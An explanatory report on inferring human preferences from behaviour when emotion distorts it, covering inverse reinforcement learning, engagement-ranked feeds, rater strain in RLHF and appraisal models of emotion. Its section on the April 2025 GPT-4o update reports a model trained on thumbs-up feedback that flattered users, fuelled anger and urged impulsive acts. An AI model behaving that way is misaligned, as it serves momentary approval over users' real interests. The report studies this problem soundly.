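# Simple models of human emotion for inferring preferences from behaviour

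## What is being proposed, and what problem would it solve?

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists and market researchers practise a simple form of it when they offer someone a choice between two cars and note which one the person picks. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took it up because nobody knows how to write down everything that matters to people, and a machine that pursues an incomplete list of goals may do great damage to whatever is missing. A machine that learned people's preferences by watching them would not need anyone to write the list.

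People often act against their own wishes. They lose their tempers, panic and give in to cravings, and a machine that treated every such act as a considered choice would infer preferences they do not have. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested giving the machine a simple model of human emotional states, good enough to prevent the worst of these errors. An emotional state here is a temporary condition, such as anger or fear, that has causes and changes behaviour.

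Russell uses "preference" to mean which of two whole future lives a person would rather have, if she could watch a fully detailed film of each. He bases three principles for machine design on this idea. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The machine learns these preferences without adopting them. A robot that watches Russell's morning routine should learn that he wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself. Nor will a robot that sees people lose their tempers start losing its own. The danger is that it will infer from their outbursts a preference that nobody has, and act on it.

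### Inferring a reward function

A reward function puts preferences in a form a machine can calculate with by giving each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the usual framework. A person in some situation picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation that depends partly on chance. She chooses her actions to maximise her expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. Reinforcement learning, the technique behind programs that taught themselves to play superhuman chess, starts from a known reward function and searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward function, given the behaviour.

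The idea came to Russell in 1997, when he and two colleagues who studied the movements of flies and cockroaches wanted to train a simulated insect but did not know what reward an insect's gait maximises. While walking down a sloping road in Berkeley, he noticed that the slope and broken paving altered his step, and realised that they had the problem backwards, because they already had the behaviour and lacked the reward. He and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms in 2000. Econometricians had worked on a similar problem since the late 1970s, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields have converged on closely related mathematics. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of uses Google Maps data. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality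 by 16 to 24 per cent.

Several reward functions can usually explain the same behaviour, so a careful learner keeps many candidates in play and weighs them against one another. Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic:

P(reward function | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last term is the prior, the probability the learner assigned to that reward function before observing any behaviour. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of the behaviour if the person had those preferences. The learner multiplies the two for each candidate and scales the results so that they add to 1. The sign ∝, "proportional to", stands for that scaling. The result is the learner's updated degree of belief in each candidate.

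Russell illustrates this with a robot, Robbie, who wonders whether a woman called Harriet prefers aisle seats to window seats. The airline gives her a window seat, and she does not check the seat map for an aisle seat, although she could. Someone who really cared about aisle seats would probably have checked, so Robbie now thinks it more likely that she is roughly indifferent or prefers the window. But he also assumes that Harriet probably noticed which seat she had and probably was not in a hurry. If she had not noticed or had been in a hurry, her failure to check would be weak evidence. How much someone's behaviour reveals about their preferences depends on their condition at the time, and hurry is only one of the conditions that matter.

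### Noisy rationality

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, and to supply one the learner must assume something about how preferences turn into acts. It could assume that people always choose the best option, but then a single slip would rule out the person's true reward function for good. Most researchers therefore assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: people usually choose the better option and err at random, less often as the error costs more. A simplified version of the formula in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) reads:

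P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

P(action) is the probability that the person takes an action in her present situation. The value is how good that action is for her by her own reward function, including what follows if she acts well afterwards. The exponential function, exp, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets, so every action gets a positive number and better actions get larger ones. Dividing each number by the total for all available actions turns the numbers into probabilities. β (beta) sets how reliably she picks better actions. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the probability that she takes the best action approaches 1, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains.

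Suppose β is 1 and Harriet has two options. She takes the better one 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 unit more to her than the other, and 95 per cent of the time if it is worth 3 units more. This matches common experience, in which people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites this property as an advantage of the formula.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the whole calculation for Harriet's decision, simplified to a choice between an aisle seat and a window seat. Suppose Robbie starts with three equally plausible candidates for her preferences: the aisle seat is worth 2 units more to her than the window seat, the same, or 2 units less. With β at 1, the chance that she chooses the window seat is 12 per cent under the first candidate, 50 per cent under the second and 88 per cent under the third. When she chooses it, Robbie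 scales these chances to add up to 100 per cent. Robbie now believes there is an 8 per cent chance that she prefers the aisle, a 33 per cent chance that she doesn't care and a 59 per cent chance that she prefers the window.

Noisy rationality is convenient, but it also has theoretical support. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions a derivation in which a person must spend energy to find out which option is best, and so does not always find out. Econometricians derive the same formula by assuming that people always choose the best option but the observer sees only part of what they are responding to, so their choices look random (Rawat and Rust give the details). Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume that behaviour is optimal, or optimal with some randomness added, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).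 Noisy rationality also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that developers typically keep β constant in this training, which amounts to treating every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform random noise.

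Anger biases a person towards shouting, hitting and refusing, sometimes even when doing so is very bad for her. Noisy rationality assumes that people hardly ever make such serious mistakes. A learner that reasons correctly from this wrong assumption, and repeatedly sees her act this way, will tend to infer that she wanted the result. This is misattribution, which means crediting a person with a preference when something else caused the act. How much this matters in practice is an empirical question. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming noisy rationality badly damaged inference, though a roughly correct model of the irrationality often repaired much of the damage.

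### Lee Sedol's losing move and Harriet's slap

Russell begins his own argument with an example from Go rather than one about emotion. When the Go master Lee Sedol lost his match to the program AlphaGo, he played one or more moves that guaranteed his defeat. A learner that assumed he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. The reasonable conclusion is that he wanted to win but could not work out the right move. A learner needs some information about the mental process that connects what people want to what they do in order to reach that conclusion.

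Emotion also affects how people's preferences lead to behaviour, and Russell does not regard it as simply a defect. People's preferences consist partly of love and gratitude, and an act that springs from these can be rational even without deliberation. Other emotional acts look foolish afterwards to the people who did them. In Russell's example, Harriet, angry and frustrated, slaps a recalcitrant ten-year-old called Alice, and may regret it at once. Robbie, a robot who sees the slap, should "typically, although not in all cases" attribute it to anger, frustration and poor self-control rather than sadism. The qualification is needed because some people are cruel, and a robot that attributed every blow to anger would fail to recognise their cruelty.

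Elsewhere in the book Russell gives sadism a mathematical form. He writes a person's overall utility as her own well-being plus a caring factor multiplied by the well-being of someone else. For Harriet and Alice that would be:

U(Harriet) = w(Harriet) + C × w(Alice)

If the caring factor C is positive, Harriet gains when Alice does well. If it is zero, she is indifferent to Alice. If it is negative, she gains from Alice's suffering even when her own circumstances stay the same. Robbie's question about the slap is whether C is positive or negative.

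Lee's case and Harriet's need different solutions. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell defended preference inference by assuming that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one, which he called minimal rationality. For example, someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money. Under this assumption, a learner can discount Lee's moves in difficult positions and rely on those in easy ones. The assumption helps much less with Harriet. Refraining from slapping a child takes no calculation, so a learner that treats easy choices as reliable evidence would conclude that Harriet preferred to slap the child. Russell listed acts done in temper and later regretted as a separate deviation from the limits on calculation, so no model of those limits would solve Harriet's case.

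According to Russell, Robbie instead needs some understanding of what causes emotional states, how they change over time in response to events, and how they affect action. In the scene with Alice, the cause of Harriet's anger might be Alice's defiance. The anger rises and, after a while, subsides. While it lasts, it makes a slap far more likely. If Robbie knew this, Robbie would expect no slaps on a calm morning, whereas a sadistic Harriet might well slap Alice even then.

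People can infer what someone else wants by using their own mind as a model of the other person's, without knowing how either works. A child can reason that if she wanted something, she would do just what her mother is doing, so her mother must want that thing. Russell observes that machines cannot simulate an experience internally to see what emotion it would bring. They have to get that knowledge from outside.

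He also points out that emotion can be a source of information about what people want. Suppose Alice is refusing to do her homework, and Harriet is furious because she badly wants Alice to have a better chance in life than she had. Harriet's outburst is poor evidence that she wants Alice hurt, but good evidence that she cares how Alice gets on. A robot that ignored everything people did in anger would miss the evidence that Harriet cares.

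Russell concludes that it "ought to be possible" to create rudimentary models of emotional states that are good enough to avoid "the most egregious errors" in inferring preferences. He does not claim that anyone has built one. His discussion of emotion fills two paragraphs and contains no algorithm or experiment, though it refers to neuroscience that was beginning to explain some emotional states and to computational work on detecting and predicting them. The best support he offers is that people manage to learn one another's preferences from behaviour. This gives less support for machines doing the same, because people rely partly on the inner simulation that he says machines cannot perform.

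### What counts as a worst error

Russell does not say which errors are the egregious ones, and without knowing that, nobody could tell whether a rudimentary model was good enough. To make his phrase definite, this report defines a worst error as one where the machine infers a preference with the wrong sign, acts on it, and causes harm that is large or hard to undo. This working definition is the report's own and does not come from Russell or the research literature.

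If the machine gets the sign wrong, it will conclude that a person wants what she wants to avoid, or the reverse. If Robbie only underestimates how much Harriet cares about Alice, his plans for the two of them will be somewhat off. But if he believes that C is negative when it is positive, his efforts to please Harriet will harm her interests, and trying harder will do more harm.

The condition about acting is there because a false belief does little damage while the machine still asks first. Russell uses an example to show why an uncertain machine would ask. Robbie, the machine, is considering booking Harriet into an expensive hotel, and he thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to +60. Going ahead is worth 10 on average. If he proposes the plan and lets her veto it, he gets 0 in the 40 per cent of cases in which she would hate the hotel and an average of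 30 in the other 60 per cent. That averages 18 overall, so asking is better, but only while he is unsure.

Robbie can also become sure of something false. In another of Russell's examples, he starts out certain that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when the true figure is 12 cents. Her choices keep surprising him, but he explains each one as a small mistake on her part and ends up convinced that the value is 25 cents. A learner with no notion of anger may be in a similar position, because the true explanation of an outburst is not among those it considers, and observing more outbursts will not add it.

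Russell sympathises with the economist John Harsanyi's view that sadistic wishes should count for nothing when adding up several people's interests. A Robbie that misread the slap and followed this rule might ignore everything Harriet wants for Alice or try to keep the two apart, and either harm would be hard to undo.

The definition excludes many ordinary mistakes. Suppose Robbie watches Harriet shop while she is hungry, and he later orders her too much chocolate. He has overestimated how much she likes chocolate, but she does like it, and she can tell him to order less next week. An emotion model could leave such errors uncorrected and still meet the standard if it stopped the machine from acting on a reversed preference where the harm would be serious.

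## What goes wrong when a learner ignores emotion?

A learner can cope with random slips by watching for longer, because slips in one direction roughly cancel slips in the other. But anger pushes Harriet towards shouting nearly every time she feels it, so watching her for longer doesn't cancel out its effect.

### Why more data can make the error worse

Suppose Harriet would rather speak calmly to Alice than shout at her, and the difference is worth 2 units to her. With β at 1, noisy rationality implies that she shouts on 12 per cent of occasions. Suppose that is accurate when she is calm, but that when she is angry she shouts on 88 per cent. Robbie mostly sees the two of them at homework time, so Harriet is angry on 80 per cent of the occasions he observes. Overall, she shouts on 73 per cent of them:

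0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73

If Robbie knows nothing about anger, he will look for the preference that would make a noisily rational person shout 73 per cent of the time. He will conclude that shouting is worth about 1 unit more to her than speaking calmly, when in fact she prefers speaking calmly.

After ten occasions, his estimate of how often she shouts has a typical error of about 14 percentage points, so he should still allow that she may be indifferent. After a thousand, the typical error is 1.4 points, so he will be almost certain that she likes shouting and will no longer have the doubt that might have led him to ask her.

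Purely random behaviour could not mislead Robbie this badly. If Harriet sometimes chose by tossing a coin, her rate of shouting would rise from 12 per cent towards 50 per cent but never beyond it. Robbie would underestimate how much she prefers to speak calmly, but he would still know that she does.

The size of the error also depends on when Robbie watches Harriet. If she were angry on only 20 per cent of the occasions he saw, she would shout on 27 per cent of them, and he would infer that she prefers calm speech by 1 unit instead of 2. With these numbers, he would infer that she prefers shouting if she were angry more than half the times he saw her. A machine that people turn to mainly when something has gone wrong could easily see them angry that often.

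### Malice, approval and lasting wishes

A learner's errors depend on the emotion and on the behaviour it observes. It can mistake an outburst for malice, as Robbie would if he took Harriet's slap as a sign of sadism. That example is a thought experiment, and the evidence from deployed systems concerns two other errors.

A learner can mistake attention for approval. Someone may read an insulting post to the end and write a furious reply while wishing she had never seen it. If the learner treats her reading time and reply as signs that she liked the post, it will show her more posts like it.

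A learner that ignores emotion can also mistake a passing wish for a lasting one. Suppose Harriet, furious with her manager, asks Robbie to help her resign. Robbie is right that she wants to resign now, but he goes wrong if he assumes she will still want to tomorrow and sends the letter.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a milder example. A guest at a party eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will move it somewhere else. The paper uses a mathematical model of someone scrolling through social media posts to show what happens when the platform is in the host's position.

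In the model, the user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. A post appeals to her impulsive side with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness", and she then moves on to the next post without thinking. Her reflective side decides whether to leave only when a post has no such appeal. It gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post it wants another with probability q. Each post also takes time that would be worth W to her if she did something else.

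A visit therefore has two phases. She first views the posts she wants, which number 1/(1 − q) on average. She then goes on scrolling, though she would rather stop, for another p/(1 − p) posts on average. Adding up the two phases gives:

Average number of posts = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average value of the visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, she does not visit. Suppose, for example, that v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so she wants ten posts and gains 0.5 from each. The platform then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

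| Moreishness (p) | Average number of posts viewed | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform can measure the number of posts but not their value to her. In its data, engagement rises steadily until she quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit from visiting.

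The platform also couldn't tell from the length of her visits whether their value had risen or fallen. An increase from 10 posts to 14 might mean that the content had become more moreish, in which case the value of a visit fell from 5 to 1. Or it might mean that her reflective side now wanted 14 posts, in which case the value rose from 5 to 7. A platform that cared only about its users' happiness would have the same difficulty, because it would still have to interpret their behaviour.

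This is a theoretical result about impulse in general, and the model doesn't include anger or fear. Impulsive appeal isn't always bad for the user. In another of the paper's examples, posts that are more moreish are also more valuable, and engagement and value rise together at first but later diverge. The model also assumes that the reflective side's wishes are the user's real preferences, which behaviour cannot confirm.

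### Anger in Twitter's ranking

Social media companies infer approval from attention on a very large scale. Their ranking algorithms predict which posts a user will reply to, share or linger over, and place those posts first. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether the posts Twitter (now X) chose this way were the ones its users said they wanted.

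In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. This helped to rule out the possibility that a feed was angry only because the person liked to follow angry accounts. The participants then saw both sets in random order. For each post, they rated the emotions of the post's author and their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

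The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the most recent posts. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings vary from post to post. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

| Participants' ratings | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
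| Wanting to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's algorithm chose much angrier posts, especially about politics, and they made readers angrier. Participants wanted the algorithm's political posts less than the ones they would have seen in date order. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm. This is what one would expect if anger holds people's attention without winning their approval.

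Milli and colleagues also took the roughly twenty posts they had for each participant and picked the ten that the participant most wanted to see. These posts contained less anger than Twitter's selection and left readers happier and less angry.

The audit did not record what people did after a post had made them angry, so it cannot show that their anger caused the engagement. There are other ways to explain the results:

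- People may not say what they really want. Someone may enjoy an angry post but prefer to tell a researcher that she doesn't. Economists often trust behaviour over surveys for reasons like this.
- They may object to the politics and not to the anger. When the researchers selected posts by what participants said they wanted, hostility fell mainly because attacks on the participant's own side dropped out. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.
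- Twitter may have wanted engagement for its own sake, since it earned money from advertising. In that case the algorithm may have done its job well, and the job was never to find out what users wanted.

Rating some twenty posts in a row may also have tired people, although the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. The finding about anger seems fairly reliable, because the language model GPT-4 judged the posts in broadly the same way as the participants. The finding about what people want is less certain, because it rests on a smaller difference and because participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection across all posts.

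Some further support comes from an experiment that compared several methods of ranking people's feeds over two months and about 20 million posts (Northwestern University, 2026). One method, which gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts, reduced exposure to toxic content while people enjoyed the platform as much as before. They do not seem to have missed the posts that an engagement-based ranking would have shown them.

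For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 X users in the United States about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition. They used a language model to identify the values expressed by posts in each person's feed, and measured the match as a correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. Posts from the accounts that people followed matched their stated values moderately well, at 0.30. The values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts had a slight negative correlation with people's stated values, at −0.15.

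People tended to like and repost things that fitted their values, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41 depending on the action and the person's party. For replies, the correlations were close to zero (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). People often reply in order to argue. X's algorithm nevertheless gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so it may give the most weight to the signal that is least informative about approval. In an interview with Stanford University (2026), Epstein said that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure.

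Epstein and colleagues did not measure anger, and they say experiments are still needed to test whether angry or combative replies cause the mismatch. They also had little data on individual behaviour, with 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. When they repeated the study, the overall pattern mostly held, but the algorithm's choices now matched Republicans' values very slightly.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

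A chatbot company gets more direct feedback than a social network, because users can press a button to say whether they liked an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

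OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

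A learner that relies on thumbs-up ratings could treat a passing wish as a lasting one. Suppose someone has just quarrelled with her sister and asks ChatGPT whether to cut off contact. She may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that takes her side. That rating records how she felt about the answer that evening, and she is unlikely to change it a week later. OpenAI said in its first statement about the update that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

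Before the release, OpenAI had tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, which mostly measure people's immediate reactions. The test was therefore open to the same error as the training. A larger test would have made OpenAI more confident but no more likely to notice the problem. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

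The thumbs-up data may not have been the main cause. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for the separate effect of each change.

Even if the buttons were to blame, users' emotions might not have been, since calm people also enjoy hearing that they are right. The case is good evidence that approval at the time can be a poor guide to what serves people, but only weak evidence that users' emotional states were the reason.

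### Could the raters' own emotions distort the data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies largely on paid raters, who, unlike customers giving a thumbs-up, have no personal stake in the conversation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that the raters' emotional states could still affect the data.

Some raters have to read conversations about abuse, violence or suicide. Some may also have labelled harmful material for safety systems, often with heavy workloads and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged strain may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and delay practical advice. A model that learned from their choices would respond the same way, especially to users in distress.

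The arithmetic resembles the mixture of calm and angry occasions in Harriet's case:

average preference = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the probability that raters choose the more comforting answer when they are not under strain, f is the share of labels that strain affects, and δ (delta) is how much strain changes that probability in those labels. In the paper's illustration, unstrained raters choose each answer half the time, so p₀ is 0.5. Strain affects 20 per cent of the labels and raises the probability in them by 0.15. The average probability therefore rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, to 0.53.

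Developers then fit a reward function to these choices, commonly by assuming that raters are noisily rational with β = 1. The difference in reward between the comforting answer and the other is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the comforting one. When p is 0.5 the difference is 0, and when p is 0.53 it is about 0.12. The fitted function therefore gives the comforting answer a slightly higher reward, although unstrained raters had no preference.

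Training can magnify the difference. Developers reward the model for high-scoring answers but penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, this multiplies the odds of the model giving the comforting answer rather than the other one by exp(0.12/λ), where λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty. The odds rise by 13 per cent if λ is 1 and more than triple if it is 0.1. Real training may fall short of this, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that the size of any effect in practice is unknown.

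The shift of 0.03 already accounts for how few raters are distressed, and it stays the same whether there are a thousand labels or a million. It would disappear only if strain pushed some raters towards comfort and others equally far away from it.

Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to detect. Suppose a thousand raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1. By the authors' calculation, their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes any measurement of the shift less precise, though it does not enlarge the shift itself. Developers who check the reward function against fresh labels might also miss the problem, because the function would appear accurate if those labels came from the same strained workforce.

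All of this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that preference raters went through such a change, or that it affected any particular model. The evidence of strain comes mainly from workers in content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of them also compare answers for training.

They predict that a rater's preference for validating answers will grow as she sees more distressing material. Only a company with records of individual raters could check this. They also propose a test that outsiders could run on finished models, using 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral. If the hypothesis is right, unconditional validation should appear mostly in the answers to distressing prompts. But this test could not show that strained raters were the cause, because a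 company might have designed its model to behave that way, or the behaviour might come from other training data.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the hypothesis yet, but there is evidence that people's labelling changes as they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looks at people who sorted images into ten categories. They were right 94.9 per cent of the time on average, but one was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. In later batches they more often gave the same label several times in a row, perhaps because they were tired and had stopped thinking about each text.

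These two studies concern attention and fatigue, and neither shows that a shared emotional state shifts many people's preferences in the same direction. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, found that choosing labellers according to their mood and tiredness reduced errors, but the labellers were simulated and programmed so that mood and tiredness affected their performance.

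A controlled experiment would be more informative. Researchers could ask people to compare the same answers in neutral and stressful conditions, and see whether stress made them more likely to choose comforting answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest a similar study, but warn that it would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

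## What causes an emotional state, and how long does it last?

To allow for Harriet's anger, Robbie has to know when she is angry. He can't work it out by imagining how he would feel in her place, so he needs rules about which events are likely to anger her and how quickly the anger fades.

### How people's appraisals produce emotions

Appraisal theory, a long-standing idea in psychology, offers rules of the first kind. It holds that an emotion comes from a person's appraisal of an event, meaning her evaluation of it against her own goals and expectations. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, list the main questions that such an evaluation answers:

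- Did she get what she wanted?
- How likely was this outcome?
- Who caused it, and with what intention?
- Could she influence the situation?

Suppose Harriet wants Alice to finish her homework and expects her to do it, but Alice throws her exercise book across the room. This surprises Harriet and blocks something she wants. She blames Alice, who seems to have done it on purpose, and thinks she can still make Alice pick the book up. According to the theory, this combination typically produces anger. Different answers produce different emotions, as these simplified examples show.

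| What happens | Harriet's appraisal | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Alice throws her exercise book across the room | Bad, unexpected and Alice's fault, but Harriet can still do something about it | Anger |
| The school rings to say that Alice has not arrived | Perhaps very bad, uncertain and beyond Harriet's control | Fear |
| Harriet realises that she has thrown away Alice's finished essay | Bad, and Harriet's own fault | Guilt |
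| Alice turns up safely, having missed her bus | The bad outcome that Harriet expected did not happen | Relief |

Harriet's appraisal may be mistaken. Perhaps Alice threw the book because she needs glasses and cannot read it. Harriet will still be angry as long as she believes Alice is being defiant, so Robbie has to keep track of her beliefs as well as the facts. Psychologists proposed appraisal theory to explain why the same event can provoke different emotions in different people.

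Houlihan and colleagues mention a study of 6,000 real-life events in which a simple program received people's appraisals of each event, as ratings of 25 aspects, and had to pick the emotion the person reported from a list of 14. It was right 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. Appraisals are clearly informative, but the program still got almost half the events wrong, even with human ratings. Robbie would usually have to estimate Harriet's appraisals himself.

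### Predicting how a game-show player will feel

Houlihan and colleagues built a model that estimates appraisals from a bare description of events. It covers a game called Split or Steal, from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two players, Arthur and Bella, compete for a pot of, say, $100,000. Each secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, they get $50,000 each. If only one steals, that player takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. They can talk beforehand, and usually each promises to split.

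The model begins by working out what Arthur wants from the choice he makes. It assumes that he cares to some degree about winning money, about not ending up with less than Bella and about not ending up with more than her. Leaving reputation aside, a simplified version of the value he puts on an outcome is:

value = a × money won − b × amount behind Bella − c × amount ahead of Bella

The model has to infer the weights a, b and c, how confident Arthur was that Bella would split, and how much he cares what the audience will conclude about his motives. It does this by assuming that he is noisily rational and applying Bayes' rule to his choice. If he splits, the model infers that he probably trusted Bella, and that he probably cares less about money than a player who steals, and more about not leaving her with nothing.

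The model then computes how Arthur will appraise the result. Suppose he splits, believing there is an 80 per cent chance that Bella will do the same. He can expect to win 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000 on average. Counting only the money, and treating every dollar as worth the same to him, the comparisons look like this:

| Appraisal | Bella splits | Bella steals |
|---|---|---|
| What Arthur wins | $50,000 | $0 |
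| Difference from what he expected | +$10,000 | −$40,000 |
| What he would have won if Bella had chosen differently | $0 | $50,000 |
| What he would have won if he had chosen differently | $100,000 | $0 |

If Bella steals, Arthur wins nothing whatever he chooses, but he would have won $50,000 if she had kept her promise. He therefore has more reason to resent her than to regret his own choice. The full model makes comparisons like these for money, fairness and reputation, which gives 19 appraisals. It gives less weight to alternatives that were unlikely.

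Finally, the model turns the appraisals into emotions. Houlihan and colleagues fitted the rules for this step to people's judgments rather than writing them by hand. Under the fitted rules, a player feels more envy if he has fallen further behind than he expected, and if a different choice by his opponent would have left him less far behind. He feels more gratitude if he wins more than he expected, or if his opponent could have exploited him but did not.

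The judgments came from 554 people recruited online. They watched a clip of two players negotiating, and then saw the size of the pot, both players' choices and a photograph of a player. The pots ranged from $2 to about $207,000. For each game they predicted how strongly the player would feel each of 20 emotions, from devastation to joy. To test the model, the researchers collected predictions from 1,512 people about 20 particular players, whose photographs came with short descriptions such as "Software engineer at Google".

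The researchers compared the full model with two cut-down versions. The scores below measure how closely each version agreed with people's predictions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Agreement on all predictions | Agreement on how players differ |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Ignores what a player's choice reveals about him | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Considers only money | 0.66 | 0.12 |

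The cut-down versions predict fairly well overall, perhaps because it takes little insight to see that winners will be happier than losers. They are almost useless for predicting how one player's reaction will differ from another's. For example, people thought a software engineer would mind being exploited more than a city council member would, so they predicted that the engineer would feel more envy if his opponent stole the pot. A robot that looks after one person needs to make this kind of distinction. Even the full model made it only moderately well, although it was given people's ratings of what each player cared about and expected. People also disagreed with each other about how the players would differ.

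Houlihan and colleagues modelled how observers think about players' emotions. They did not ask the players how they felt or test whether the observers were right. If people share a mistaken idea about what causes envy, the model will have learned that mistake. The model also leaves out fear and hope, because it only covers reactions to an outcome the player already knows.

Split or Steal is also easier for a learner than Harriet's living room because Arthur makes his choice before the result can upset him. The model can infer his preferences from the choice and then predict his emotion. Harriet is already angry when she slaps Alice, so Robbie needs to know about her anger to infer what she wants, but he can't predict her anger without knowing what she wants. He can start from what he has learned about her on calmer days.

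### American football and family violence

*Family Violence and Football* (Card and Dahl, 2010) provides field evidence that expectations matter. It examined whether men in the United States became more violent towards their wives and girlfriends when the local professional football team lost.

Violence could rise after a defeat for many reasons other than the defeat itself, so the researchers compared games with the same point spread, the margin by which the betting market expects one team to beat the other. The spread predicts results well on average, and luck largely decides who wins among these games. If violence is higher after the losses than after the wins, the result itself is probably the reason.

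Card and Dahl matched 866 Sunday games played by six teams between 1995 and 2006 with reports to 763 police agencies. They counted reports of men assaulting or threatening their partners at home between noon and midnight. These reports rose by about 10 per cent when the local team lost a game that bettors had expected it to win by at least four points. Losing a game that bettors had expected to be close had a quarter to a third as much effect, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate analysis of the games that mattered most to fans, losing had no clear effect when bettors had expected a loss. Unexpected wins did not reduce violence.

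The researchers' formula for the risk that a man loses control during an argument after his team loses is:

risk after a loss = h₀ + α × p

Here h₀ is the risk when the result is no surprise, p is the probability he gave his team of winning, and α (alpha) is how strongly disappointment affects him. If he gave his team an 80 per cent chance of winning, a loss raises the risk four times as much as it would if he had given it a 20 per cent chance.

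The size of the effect also depended on how much the fans cared. Unexpected losses raised violence by 20 per cent when the opponent was a traditional rival and by 8 per cent when it was not. They had little effect once the local team had no realistic chance of reaching the playoffs. This fits appraisal theory, in which an event provokes a strong reaction only if it matters to a person and differs from what she expected.

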